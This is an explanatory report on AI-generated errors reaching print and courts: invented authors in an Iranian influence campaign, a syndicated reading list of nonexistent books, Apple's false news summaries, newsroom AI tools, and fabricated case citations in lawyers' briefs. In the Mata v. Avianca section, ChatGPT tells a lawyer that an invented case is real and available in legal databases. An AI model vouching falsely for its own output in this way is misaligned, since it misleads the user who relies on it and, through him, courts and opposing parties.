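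In September 2026, PeaceVoice sent the Port St. Joe Star, a small weekly in Florida, a column by another invented author, "Ervin B. Hoskins". The organisation had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher, David Adlerstein, found the column thoughtful and did not check the author because he trusted PeaceVoice, which hadn't known that Hoskins was invented.

There were public clues by then, though an editor would have had to doubt Hoskins before looking for them. Meta had removed his Instagram account in August, and location information on his social media accounts pointed to Iran, although he was supposedly American. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) notes that the name Michael Harrison had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Hoskins's portrait was also artificial. Сизов (2026), in *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються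 в американських інтернет-виданнях*, reports that OpenAI's online checking tool identified it as made with the company's own software.

OpenAI could see that the operators typed their instructions in Persian, even though they used VPNs, services that hide a user's location. It could also connect all seven names to the same operation, while an editor in Florida knew of one freelance writer. Because OpenAI could see the drafts and the requests for changes, its evidence of AI use is far stronger than any available about Blanchard or the Science article.

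NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not identify who ran the operation and said only that the activity looked like a commercial firm's work for hire. A provider also cannot see what customers do after they move to a competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an actor whose earlier campaign OpenAI had stopped and who later appeared in an operation that used Anthropic's models. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published its findings.

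Many of the requests would also have looked innocent on their own. An honest freelancer writing in a second language might well ask a chatbot to fit an article to an outlet's guidelines and draft the covering email. OpenAI's report came 15 months after the first article it found, and outsiders can't inspect the chat records behind it. Those records also don't show whether an article is true. Mina points out that the campaign's arguments could be legitimate criticism of American or Israeli policy even though the authors were invented.

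Middle East Monitor, a British site that had published at least 21 of the articles, took down the author pages. Daily Kos, an American political site, told NPR that Hoskins had posted in a community section where staff do not review posts before they are published. The section's rules forbid pretending to be someone else, but the posts were still up when NPR published its story.

### New checks and what they cost real writers

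After these cases, some outlets asked more of new contributors. Business Insider said it had strengthened its author verification but gave no details. The Grind now vets new writers and fact-checks their drafts early. Sophia Epstein, who edited the technology magazine Digital Frontier, asked writers to provide identification from their interviewees. PeaceVoice tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions, which may not help much against someone who lies about their name. Since 2025, Undark has required contributors to tick a box confirming that they understand its AI policy, but Zeller writes that "it hasn't mattered".

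Confirming a writer's identity doesn't make an article accurate. Benj Edwards at Ars Technica and the Berlingske journalist were both real staff members, so checking who they were would not have caught the false quotations in their articles.

This suspicion mainly hurts writers whom editors don't yet know. Maher told Zeller that he now has to mistrust anyone new who approaches him, and that this hurts junior people most. Kevin Edwards called it unfortunate that he must treat new writers with such suspicion. Some of the warning signs also fit honest beginners. A young writer may have little online presence and no well-known bylines, and one who lives abroad may need to be paid through PayPal. Demanding identification from interviewees could deter people who agreed to talk only if their names weren't published.

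Hune-Brown had always tried to answer every thoughtful pitch. After weeks of investigating Goldiee, he reread the other pitches in his inbox and could see only signs of AI. He thought promising young writers were probably among the senders, but he couldn't bear to look for them. Checking with one or two of a writer's interviewees takes an editor longer than rejecting every unfamiliar writer, but an honest beginner can pass that check as easily as a famous journalist.

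## Summaries and supplements published without an editor's check

Dispatch and The Local caught false authors because their editors read each piece before buying it. Some publishers buy finished pages from a supplier and print them unread, or run a writing tool inside their own publishing system that produces more text than anyone checks. Usually nobody in these cases means to deceive readers. Each person assumes that someone else, or the software, has got the facts right.

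### The summer reading list

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed "Heat Index", a summer guide that recommended novels that didn't exist. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer in Chicago, produced much of it. In a Washington Post interview, reprinted by IBJ as *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up*, he said he had started in February for a March deadline, without knowing which newspapers would run it. He said he had considered looking at Goodreads, a book-rating site, or calling local bookshops for the reading list, but instead asked a chatbot and didn't check the answer. He wasn't sure whether he had used ChatGPT or Claude.

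Buscaglia's client was King Features, a unit of the magazine company Hearst that sells comics, puzzles and columns to newspapers. King Features forbids its writers to create content with AI, and it said Buscaglia hadn't disclosed his use of it. Bauder (2025) writes in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* that it was not clear who at the company was responsible for editing Buscaglia. Without an editor checking the work, a ban like this depends on writers admitting that they used AI.

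The Sun-Times's circulation department then bought the section to save money. According to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*, Melissa Bell, chief executive of the paper's owner, Chicago Public Media, approved the deal quickly and later listed her quick approval among five human mistakes behind the episode. Nobody at her company read the 64 pages. Victor Lim, the company's spokesman, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that it had not historically reviewed inserts from King Features because it "falsely made the assumption" that a newspaper publisher would have an editorial process. The Inquirer had used King Features for more than 40 years, and its newsroom had no part in the section either.

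The Sun-Times admitted that it had not said an outside company made the section. The list therefore looked like the work of the paper's own staff, which gave readers even less reason to be suspicious.

Ten of the 15 recommended books did not exist, according to Bell's apology, which Belshaw quotes in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*. Literary Hub's *Looks like The Chicago Sun-Times used AI to write a reading list* adds that they were the first ten on the list. The authors were real and mostly famous. The list credited Andy Weir, who wrote *The Martian*, with a thriller called *The Last Algorithm*, and Min Jin Lee with a novel called *Nightshade Market*. Lee replied on X that she had not written it and was not going to.

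A new novel by a well-known living author is one of the easiest things in a newspaper to check, because any bookshop's website would list it. An editor who followed fiction might not have needed to look it up.

### Who found the books and what the companies changed

The first known complaint came from the book blogger Tina TBR, who posted a photograph of the list on Instagram on the evening of Monday 19 May and noted that many of the titles were fake. By then the section had been out in Chicago for a day and in Philadelphia for four. The Sun-Times missed her post. One of her followers put the picture on Bluesky at 6:04 the next morning, and at 8:44 an executive emailed Bell, who at first thought the photograph was an AI-generated joke. The paper announced at 9:19 that it was looking into the matter. The first news report, 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List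 With Books That Don't Exist*, appeared at 10:46. Buscaglia told the site that he was "completely embarrassed".

The false books led people to errors that were much harder to notice. Buscaglia admitted to the Sun-Times that he had also used AI for his other stories in the supplement. Beres and Warzel (2025) examined the supplement for The Atlantic in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, and eWeek credits the magazine with identifying numerous fabricated quotations, experts and citations. One article quoted Brianna Madia, who wrote a book about living in a van, as discussing hammocks with Outside magazine in 2023, but her interviews with the magazine were from 2017 and 2019 and did not mention hammocks. Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025) reproduces a similar search for a Jennifer Campos at the University of Colorado. The university's website mentioned only a graduating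 student of that name, who works in advertising. These errors would probably have stood if the reading list hadn't been so obviously wrong, because few people would check a remark about hammocks.

King Features dropped Buscaglia. It declined to answer Ragan's questions about its AI policy, so it is unclear whether the company now checks what freelancers send in. It said only the Sun-Times and the Inquirer had used the supplement, but also referred to a "handful of publishing partners" that had acquired it. These statements don't quite match, though perhaps some partners had paid for the supplement and not yet printed it.

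The Sun-Times replaced the section in its digital edition with a letter from Bell and told print subscribers that it would not charge them for the section. Under its new policy, licensed material must state its source and must not look like the newsroom's own work, and a new standards team reviews it with the newsroom's editors. Only the review could have kept the false books out of the paper, though the labelling rules would have usefully told readers who made the list. The Inquirer also removed its digital copy and said it was looking at ways to vet supplements better, but neither paper could correct the printed copies already in people's homes.

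Sports Illustrated had a similar problem in 2023, as Tobitt recounts. Its website carried product reviews under invented names with AI-generated portraits. The publisher, Arena Group, had licensed the reviews from a company called AdVon Commerce, and it cited AdVon's assurance that humans had written everything. Two sources told the technology site Futurism that AI had produced some of the content. Arena ended the partnership, but AdVon's assurance was apparently its main evidence of how the reviews were made.

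### Summaries that no editor can read first

An editor at the Sun-Times could have read "Heat Index" before it was printed, but nobody at Apple or the news outlets could check the news summaries that Apple introduced on its phones in 2024 before readers saw them. Apple Intelligence condenses a group of notifications into a short alert. Willison (2024) understood that this happens on the phone itself, using a small language model made by Apple. When the BBC sends out a headline, the phone rewrites it and shows the new version under the BBC's name.

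In December 2024 one of these alerts falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. He was alive in a Pennsylvania prison. Another shortened a New York Times headline about the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, to "Netanyahu arrested", although he was still free. The phone generated both alerts from the publisher's own headline.

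The BBC's article was accurate and the false line appeared only on people's phones, so the BBC had nothing of its own to correct. It complained to Apple, and PhoneArena's *One of Apple's AI features is attacked by the BBC* quotes a BBC spokesperson saying that audiences must be able to trust anything "published in our name". MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024) reports that by 19 December the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders had called on Apple to disable the feature.

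In early January, Apple first responded by promising to make clearer when a text was a summary. Such a label warns readers that a line may be wrong, but they wouldn't have learned from it that Mangione was alive. About two weeks later, a test version of Apple's next phone software turned the summaries off for some apps, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 18.3 temporarily disables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for select apps, more* (2025). MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* explains that the finished update turned them off for news and entertainment apps. Apple also added a warning about possible errors for people who switched on the remaining summaries. It said that news summaries would return in a later update.

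About a month passed between the first reports of the Mangione alert and the suspension. Nobody outside Apple could tell how many other false alerts phones displayed in that time, because the summaries don't appear on a public page. The known examples come from people who happened to notice and save them.

Politico's Report Builder has much the same difficulty. It lets subscribers to Politico's professional service generate reports on narrow policy subjects from the site's archive. Each report is created only when a subscriber asks for it, so none of the journalists whose names and reputations stood behind the reports had seen them. Tani (2025), in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, reports complaints from unionised staff about garbled or made-up material, including an account of lobbying by a fictional guild of basket-weavers. The union had already accused Politico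 of breaking the AI rules in its contract, and MediaPost's *AI Fail* describes an arbitration hearing in July 2025 at which the tool came up.

Some publishers could have read the AI output before publishing it but chose not to. In 2025 the Flemish broadcaster VRT found that journalists listed on the Belgian sites of Elle and Marie Claire did not exist. An executive at the magazines' publisher, Ventures Media, called it a test and told VRT that AI had created the articles entirely and that nobody had reviewed them editorially. The articles now carry a notice stating that the editorial team reviewed and edited them. Either the notice or the executive's statement is false, unless staff reviewed and edited the articles after VRT's questions.

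### Reviews that failed or never took place

McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, does require a human to review what its AI tool writes. The Content Scaling Agent turns reporters' finished stories into new versions for different audiences, and McClatchy tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used it for a story on the congressman Eric Swalwell, who faced accusations of sexual assault and later resigned. *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women who had accused him. The original reporters had reviewed the new version and missed the error.

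Those reporters were the best-qualified reviewers available, but if the details all came from their own reporting, nothing in the sentence would have looked strange to them. They had to check line by line which woman had said what, in a rewrite of a story they had already finished. CJR suggests that the tool had added to their work instead of saving time. The Bee also uses the tool to make its evening roundups, which have contained mix-ups in the days of the week.

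McClatchy disputes part of this. Greg Farmer, its executive vice president of local news, said that the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made one statement. Whether the line was wrong or only unclear, the paper deleted it without a correction, apparently breaching its own policy. Because the story was about sexual assault, readers who saw the first version had good reason to want to know about the change.

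The Daily Beast, an American political tabloid, tried using AI for its "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) reports that an error got through despite the experiment's guardrails. Comparing a summary that short with the original takes a minute or two, so if the guardrails included such a comparison, it failed on an easy case.

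In May 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken ran a feature about an author with a fact box that was wrong about his prizes and books. Politiken has a tool that drafts fact boxes from its own archive, but someone had used an open AI tool instead. Amalie Kestler, the editor-in-chief, said that nobody had checked the result, which broke the paper's guidelines. The archive tool might have avoided these mistakes, though a person would still have needed to check its draft.

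Politiken's published correction linked the errors to a test of new AI tools based on the archive, although Kestler said that the archive's fact-box tool had not been used. A reader who saw only the correction could easily blame the wrong software.

### Chatbot text left in the copy

Publishers occasionally leave in a sentence that a chatbot addressed to its user. On 13 May 2026 the Telegraph published an article about Donald Trump's dealings with Chinese president Xi Jinping. About halfway down, a paragraph introduced two extra subheadings meant to keep the "authoritative, broadsheet pace". The paper soon removed the paragraph and declined to comment.

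In July, Marie Claire Australia published an article about a film of *The Odyssey* that included a comment on its own prose, recommending one phrase about a character over another because it "lands more naturally". The publisher, Are Media, said the reporter had used AI to refine the wording, as its policy allows. It called the stray text a prompt, though it reads like the chatbot's reply. The article has since been taken down. The same month, the British local news outlet Bristol Live ended a Facebook post with an offer to write alternative headlines. Commenters pointed it out, and the outlet deleted the paragraph.

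Leftovers like these are good evidence that nobody read the final text carefully, because no editor would knowingly leave them in. But they don't show that anything in the article is false, so by themselves they don't count as published AI errors. The Telegraph's account of Trump and Xi may have been accurate, and Marie Claire's reporter may have written every fact herself and asked only for help with style. Still, a reader who finds a leftover has reason to check the rest of the article, since an editor who missed a whole paragraph of chatbot text would probably have missed a wrong date too.

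The absence of a chatbot's remarks doesn't prove that an editor checked an article, because deleting them takes a few seconds and checking the facts takes much longer. Futurism found an April 2026 article on the site Space Daily that opened with "Now I have all the verified sources I need." The model wrote the word "verified", so it is not evidence that a person had checked anything.

### Correcting an article and fixing the tool

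When a reporter makes a mistake, a correction may be enough, because the reporter will probably be more careful next time. But correcting an AI tool's article doesn't make the tool more accurate unless someone also uses the error to change the tool. If a tool gets one article in 50 wrong and a newspaper publishes 100 of its articles a week, readers will see two new faulty articles a week on average, however quickly the paper corrects the old ones.

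Bloomberg began putting AI-generated summaries on its news stories in January 2025. By the end of March, The Washington Times (2025) had found at least 20 stories from which Bloomberg had removed the summary after publication. Bloomberg had said from the start that its experts would evaluate the summaries to refine the model, so the mistakes may well have helped improve it. But Bloomberg removed the summaries article by article, and each removal depended on somebody noticing the error. The newspaper's count came from a Google search, which would not pick up errors that nobody had reported.

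Suspending the tool stops new errors while the publisher looks for the cause. Apple suspended its news summaries, CNET paused its article-writing tool in 2023, and the newspaper chain Gannett paused an experiment with AI-written sports stories after errors were found. McClatchy's public response about the Swalwell article dealt only with the one sentence and the review that had passed it. If the tool can attribute one witness's words to another, it can do so again, and the same reporters will have to catch the error.

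Politiken could not have prevented its error by switching off its archive tool, because the error came from somewhere else. The paper told all staff that it was reviewing its AI guidelines. The existing guidelines already required someone to check the fact box, so a new version would help only if the paper also made the check harder to skip, for instance by having the publishing system hold each fact box until a named editor approved it.

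## Fabricated citations in court filings

Someone must sign every brief filed in an American federal court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) quotes Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which the signature certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule binds people who represent themselves as well as lawyers. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at least read the cases they cite.

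A court puts a party's filing on the docket, the official public list of filings and orders in a case, without approving its contents. A fabricated citation in a filing is a published AI error because it enters the public record, even though the court has not endorsed it. Some judges have endorsed false authorities by repeating them in their own rulings. Fabricated citations can also spread from one brief to the next. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) describes *Dec v. Mullin*, in which a US appeals court criticised lawyers for copying citations from an earlier brief without checking them, including some to cases that did not exist.

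Once a brief is filed, the opponent has to answer it and the judge has to decide whether it is right, so both have a reason to look up the authorities it cites. Legal citations make this easy. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, and anyone can enter it into a free case-law site to see which case is there. That search won't reveal a false quotation from a real case.

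An opponent who wants a lawyer punished must usually first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. A judge who can't find a cited case can issue a show-cause order without waiting for the opponent. The order tells the filing's signers to explain why they should not be punished. In the Mississippi order, which is less than two pages long and dates from December 2025, Judge Sharion Aycock summoned four lawyers and listed six cases that the court couldn't find. She told the lawyers to bring two copies of each case, which a lawyer can print in a minute or two if the case is real.

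Sanctions range from a reprimand or compulsory training to fines, removal from the case or the loss of the case itself. Rule 11 limits them to what is needed to deter the lawyer and others from doing the same thing. Judges are supposed to use them sparingly, because a judge who raises the matter may be acting "as accuser, fact finder and sentencing judge", a phrase *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) quotes from earlier rulings.

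### Mata v. Avianca

Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* traces the false citations almost day by day. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

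Schwartz had about 30 years' experience in state courts, but his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine". He first told it to argue his side, and it did so without citing any cases. When he asked for cases, and then for more, it made them up. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases.

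Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven by name. LoDuca passed the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but testified that he had assumed the cases were unpublished or hard to get. The court then ran its own search, which also failed, and ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions.

On 25 April he filed eight of them, some only as excerpts, and said he couldn't find the ninth. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a federal appeals court decision. It begins as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight, so anyone who had read the opening passages before filing it would have seen that something was wrong. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Its docket number and its page in the Federal Reporter each belonged to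 another case, and the appeals court's clerk confirmed that the decision wasn't genuine.

Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that the case was real and was in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. He did not admit that the cases came from ChatGPT until 25 May, 71 days after Avianca's reply and three weeks after Castel had threatened sanctions.

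The two lawyers and their firm shared a $5,000 fine and had to write to Mata and to every judge falsely credited with one of the six invented opinions. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, which New York's federal courts require when a judge imposes sanctions without a request from the opponent. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had owned up soon after Avianca's reply. They never asked to withdraw the original filing. The brief that their own lawyers wrote in their defence at first listed three of the fake cases among its authorities, but those lawyers noticed and corrected the mistake themselves.

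### Corrections that contained new false citations

By 2025 a lawyer accused of citing invented cases could learn from *Mata* that a quick admission was the best course. Steven Feldman cited *Mata* to show that he had behaved better than the lawyers in that case, but the ruling didn't contain the words he quoted.

Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many companies that the toy maker Flycatcher had sued over its trademarks. Failla's *Opinion and Order* describes how Feldman asked the court to dismiss the claims on 20 June 2025. Two days later Joel MacMull, the lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of errors. At least 13 of the cases in Feldman's brief did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words he had quoted. MacMull asked him to withdraw the brief and tell the court why. Feldman instead asked MacMull to check a new draft. He then wrote that he had already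 informed the court, which wasn't true, and MacMull reported the errors on 26 June.

Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered Feldman to show cause. His reply compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria and included the false quotation from *Mata*, which Failla traced to an article on a law firm's website. In August, two weeks before his hearing, he submitted a draft of another brief that cited another nonexistent case, which MacMull also caught.

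Feldman testified that he had put the first brief through three rounds of review by AI programs. He admitted that he hadn't fully checked the citations himself. He hadn't compared them with Westlaw or Lexis, although he could have used both at a bar association library. When Failla said that a quarter of his cases were nonexistent, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

On 5 February 2026 she entered a default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on its defence. The court will set the damages later. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) says the client's remaining remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice.

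In Nevada, lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a campaign group, filed a corrected brief that still contained hallucinations. They and a local lawyer, Guinasso, represented a woman in a lawsuit against several brothels. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) quotes Judge Andrew Gordon's account. Guinasso had prepared a motion with AI, and one defendant, Bistro, pointed out false citations in it. The woman's lawyers called these complaints quibbling and filed a reply that contained misquotations. Bistro reported those too, and about a month later the lawyers filed the amended papers.

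Guinasso and one of the NCOSE lawyers said the NCOSE team was supposed to double-check his citations. The six NCOSE lawyers on the case had not read the brief in which Bistro listed the errors. Gordon struck the false filings from the record and refused to reconsider his earlier dismissal of the woman's claims. He also declined her lawyers' request to put all the blame on Guinasso.

In June 2026, the Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a petition for a writ of mandamus, an order compelling a lower court or an official to act, after the plaintiffs repeatedly cited nonexistent cases. They had used a tool called LegalAI to prepare the supporting documents, which contained the first false citations. According to Buckley (2026), in *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*, less than 12 hours after the court asked about the problem, the plaintiffs filed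 a declaration citing at least four more nonexistent cases.

In all three cases, people seem to have written the correction in much the same way as the original, without reading the cited opinions. Twelve hours is enough time to look up a handful of citations. Other lawyers have done better by checking every filing, including those nobody had complained about. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes how Boies Schiller Flexner told another large firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, about errors in a motion. Sullivan & Cromwell carried out a full review, told the court about mistakes in its earlier submissions as well, and promised a corrected version.

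### Two sides that both cited nonexistent cases

Avianca's lawyers and Bistro's had an obvious reason to look up the cases the other side cited. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* points out that a lawyer who finds a fabricated authority gains a significant advantage. But opponents may not always check each other's citations, and in the Mississippi case neither side appears to have done so.

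Tom Withers, a lawyer, had sued the City of Aberdeen over unpaid legal fees. On 5 November 2025 the city asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, in a brief that cited a nonexistent case, *Miller v. City of Greenville*. Withers's lawyers responded with a brief that cited two other nonexistent cases, and the city cited three more in a separate brief about costs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* (2026) records that all four lawyers first learned of the false citations in their own filings from Judge Aycock's order of 10 December. Neither side had warned the other, even though Withers's lawyers had responded to the brief that cited *Miller*.

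Kathleen Wilson had drafted that answer with a program called First Drafts and had not checked the authorities it produced, so she was unlikely to have checked her opponent's. Kathryn Williams, who wrote the city's briefs, had used a research tool that she first said wasn't built to cover Mississippi. Her firm's policy required lawyers to verify the tool's output.

Both women came from other states, so the court's rules required each to work with a Mississippi lawyer, whose signature also appeared on her briefs. The second lawyer could have served as a check, but none of the four verified the cases. Shauncey Hunter Ridgeway discussed the drafts with Wilson but did not review the citations. Mark McClinton had let Williams add his signature to earlier filings that he hadn't read, and he didn't know she was submitting these.

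Williams argued that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases weren't real. Aycock gave her no credit for this, quoting an Alabama judge who called such an outcome a "stroke of pure luck". Correct statements of law may help explain why opponents miss fabricated citations. If a brief states a familiar rule correctly, the other side has no reason to dispute it and may never look up the case cited in support.

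On 8 June 2026 Aycock fined Williams $3,500 and Wilson $2,500, and barred both from her district's federal court for two years. She fined Ridgeway and McClinton $1,000 each and removed them from the case. She didn't think the two local lawyers had acted in bad faith, but under the standard she applied, honest carelessness was enough for a Rule 11 sanction. By then Ridgeway had checked every citation that Withers's side had filed since the case reached Mississippi, and had found a false quotation and other misstatements of the law that Aycock had not listed.

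One case can't show how often lawyers fail to check their opponents' citations, but judges elsewhere have encountered the same failure. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes a judge who wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense" after a lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed the cases his opponent cited. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the appeals court also faulted the opposing lawyers for missing the errors. Law Sites' *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* reports that a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for two briefs with fake citations but refused to award the other side its legal costs because its lawyer had not reported or even detected the fake citations. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* counts at least two cases in which judges denied fees or other relief to lawyers who had missed an opponent's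 false citations.

These judges are trying to get lawyers to check their opponents' citations by giving them a financial reason to do it. This raises a fairness problem, because the careless opponent's client has to pay for looking up cases that should never have been in the brief. A lawyer may also reasonably decide that a weak argument isn't worth several hours of reading. Checking that each case exists would be a sensible minimum. It would have caught all six nonexistent cases in Mississippi, though not the eight real cases that Feldman misquoted.

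### Who submits false citations, and who finds them

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) is the best study of the lawyers involved. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, downloaded the American entries from Charlotin's database on 9 October 2025 and kept the 114 in which the opponent or the court attributed errors in a lawyer's filing, at least tentatively, to AI. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. The rest were matters such as bankruptcy, where the parties don't divide neatly into plaintiff and defendant.

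Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small practices, and she doesn't compare her figures with their share of all filings. So the 90% doesn't show whether a brief from a small firm is more likely to contain a false citation. However, lawyers at small firms have fewer colleagues to check a draft, and their firms may pay for cheaper research tools, as Schwartz's did.

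People without lawyers accounted for 160 further American cases in the same download, or about 58% of the combined total. The share is higher in Canada. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) searched publicly available decisions from 1 January 2024 to 10 March 2026 for phrases judges use when they can't verify an authority, and for discussions of AI in legal proceedings. It found 111 decisions from 42 courts and tribunals, which flagged at least 211 nonexistent cases. Self-represented people submitted the false citations in 87 of the decisions, or 78%.

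The two percentages aren't directly comparable because the Canadian search included many tribunals, where people often appear without a lawyer, and the American figures come from a database with different rules. Unrepresented people appear to be behind most of the known cases in both countries, but the percentages don't measure how likely an unrepresented person's filing is to contain a fabricated citation.

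The figure of 211 is a minimum. In 54 of the 111 decisions, the judge mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them, and a search of published decisions can't find errors that everyone missed. However, AI may not have produced all of the citations. In 82 decisions, courts found or presumed that it had, and in the other 29 they did not settle the question. Judges often infer AI use from the errors themselves. Guam Courts' *Decision and Order Imposing Sanctions* (2026) cites a New York case in which the court rejected a lawyer's "vehement" denial, partly because of the nature of the citations.

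Macintosh Zheng found seven decisions from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. Some of the increase probably reflects judges learning to look for fake cases and to mention them in written decisions. Zheng is building a tool that verifies citations, so he benefits if the problem looks large, but others can check the published decisions he counted.

Neither study counts who found the errors. Pfefferkorn's sample mixes cases that opponents raised with those that judges discovered, and Macintosh Zheng counts only what ended up in a decision. Opponents found the false citations in *Mata* and in the Nevada case, while the judge found them in the Mississippi case. Law360's *Injury Attys Sanctioned Over AI-Hallucinated Case Citations* describes a case in which Walmart and another defendant raised the problem in their opposition brief. A co-defendant revealed Feldman's errors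 only two days after he filed, so Flycatcher's lawyers might well have found them later.

Any count based on decisions would probably understate how often opposing lawyers catch fake citations. If a lawyer privately tells an opponent about a fake case and the opponent withdraws the brief within the 21 days, the judge may never need to write about it. All the public records of cases miss these errors for the same reason, along with the corrections that went best.

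### Whether heavier sanctions would help

Penalties have grown since *Mata*. The legal-ethics blog post *Court Sanctions Lawyers From Both Sides In The Same Lawsuit* (2026) says judges seem to be losing patience. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* describes an Oregon case in which two lawyers had to pay that sum in fines and legal fees, though the judge called it a "notorious outlier". A judge in Maine imposed a lighter sanction, ordering a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and set up clear procedures at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

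The best argument for severe penalties is that the errors harm other people. An opponent's lawyer may spend hours searching for a case that doesn't exist and bill the client for the time. Oregon's chief justice, Meagan Flynn, said that when her court spends considerable time on fabricated arguments, "it comes at the expense of other cases". In Mississippi, the false citations kept Aycock from deciding the city's motion, and she cancelled a trial set for March.

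Even a larger fine doesn't compensate the opposing party, because the money goes to the court. Avianca got none of the $5,000 fine, and its lawyers hadn't asked for their costs. An order to pay the other side's fees compensates that side and rewards the lawyer who checked the citations. *Employment Lawyers, Firms On Hook For Attorney Fees After Fake Citations, Quotes* (Mealey's, 2026) describes such an order in Arizona, where two lawyers and their firms must pay the fees that Suns Legacy Partners incurred over at least 16 fake citations and quotations. Failla likewise allowed MacMull to apply for his fees.

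It is less clear that heavier penalties prevent errors. *Mata* was famous within weeks, yet Charlotin's database had passed 2,300 cases by late November 2026. That doesn't prove fines fail, since AI use has grown enormously and nobody knows how many lawyers started checking their citations because of them. But some lawyers repeated the error after a direct warning. Pfefferkorn found five involved in more than one case, including one with four in 30 days. Wilson apologised to Aycock on 20 January 2026, then filed papers citing nonexistent authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court on 16 and 18 March.

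Aycock had not yet punished Wilson when she did so. The sanctions order came almost five months after the hearing. A modest fine in January might have done more to stop the Louisiana filings than a larger one in June. Wilson told the Mississippi Free Press that further discipline would be fair (*AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case*, 2026).

Severe penalties can also discourage honesty. A lawyer has less reason to confess an error immediately if hiding it would bring much the same penalty. Courts mostly seem aware of this. The Fifth Circuit has said that a lawyer it sanctioned would probably have received a lighter penalty for being more forthcoming. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that another appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026 over nonexistent cases and fabricated quotations, and rejected the excuse that these were typos.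 In Nevada, a magistrate judge chose not to sanction lawyers for nearly a dozen AI errors, and their clients stress that the filings were withdrawn. Mealey's *Insurance Dispute Parties Brief Need For Sanctions After Counsel's AI Errors* (2026) reports that the opposing insurer has objected. Requiring those lawyers to pay the insurer's extra costs, but no fine, would reward the admission and leave the insurer no worse off.

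Judges also have to decide whom to punish. An Alabama court punished individual lawyers but spared their firm because, as Farashahi explains, it had an AI committee and had warned staff against unverified use. Clients are harder to protect. Affable lost its case because of a lawyer it had presumably trusted to know the rules. Withers and the city, whom Aycock did not accuse of anything, had 60 days to replace the lawyers who had written their briefs. Withers faced dismissal if he neither found a new lawyer nor chose to represent himself. Removing the lawyers was understandable after such a failure, but it meant further delay for both clients.

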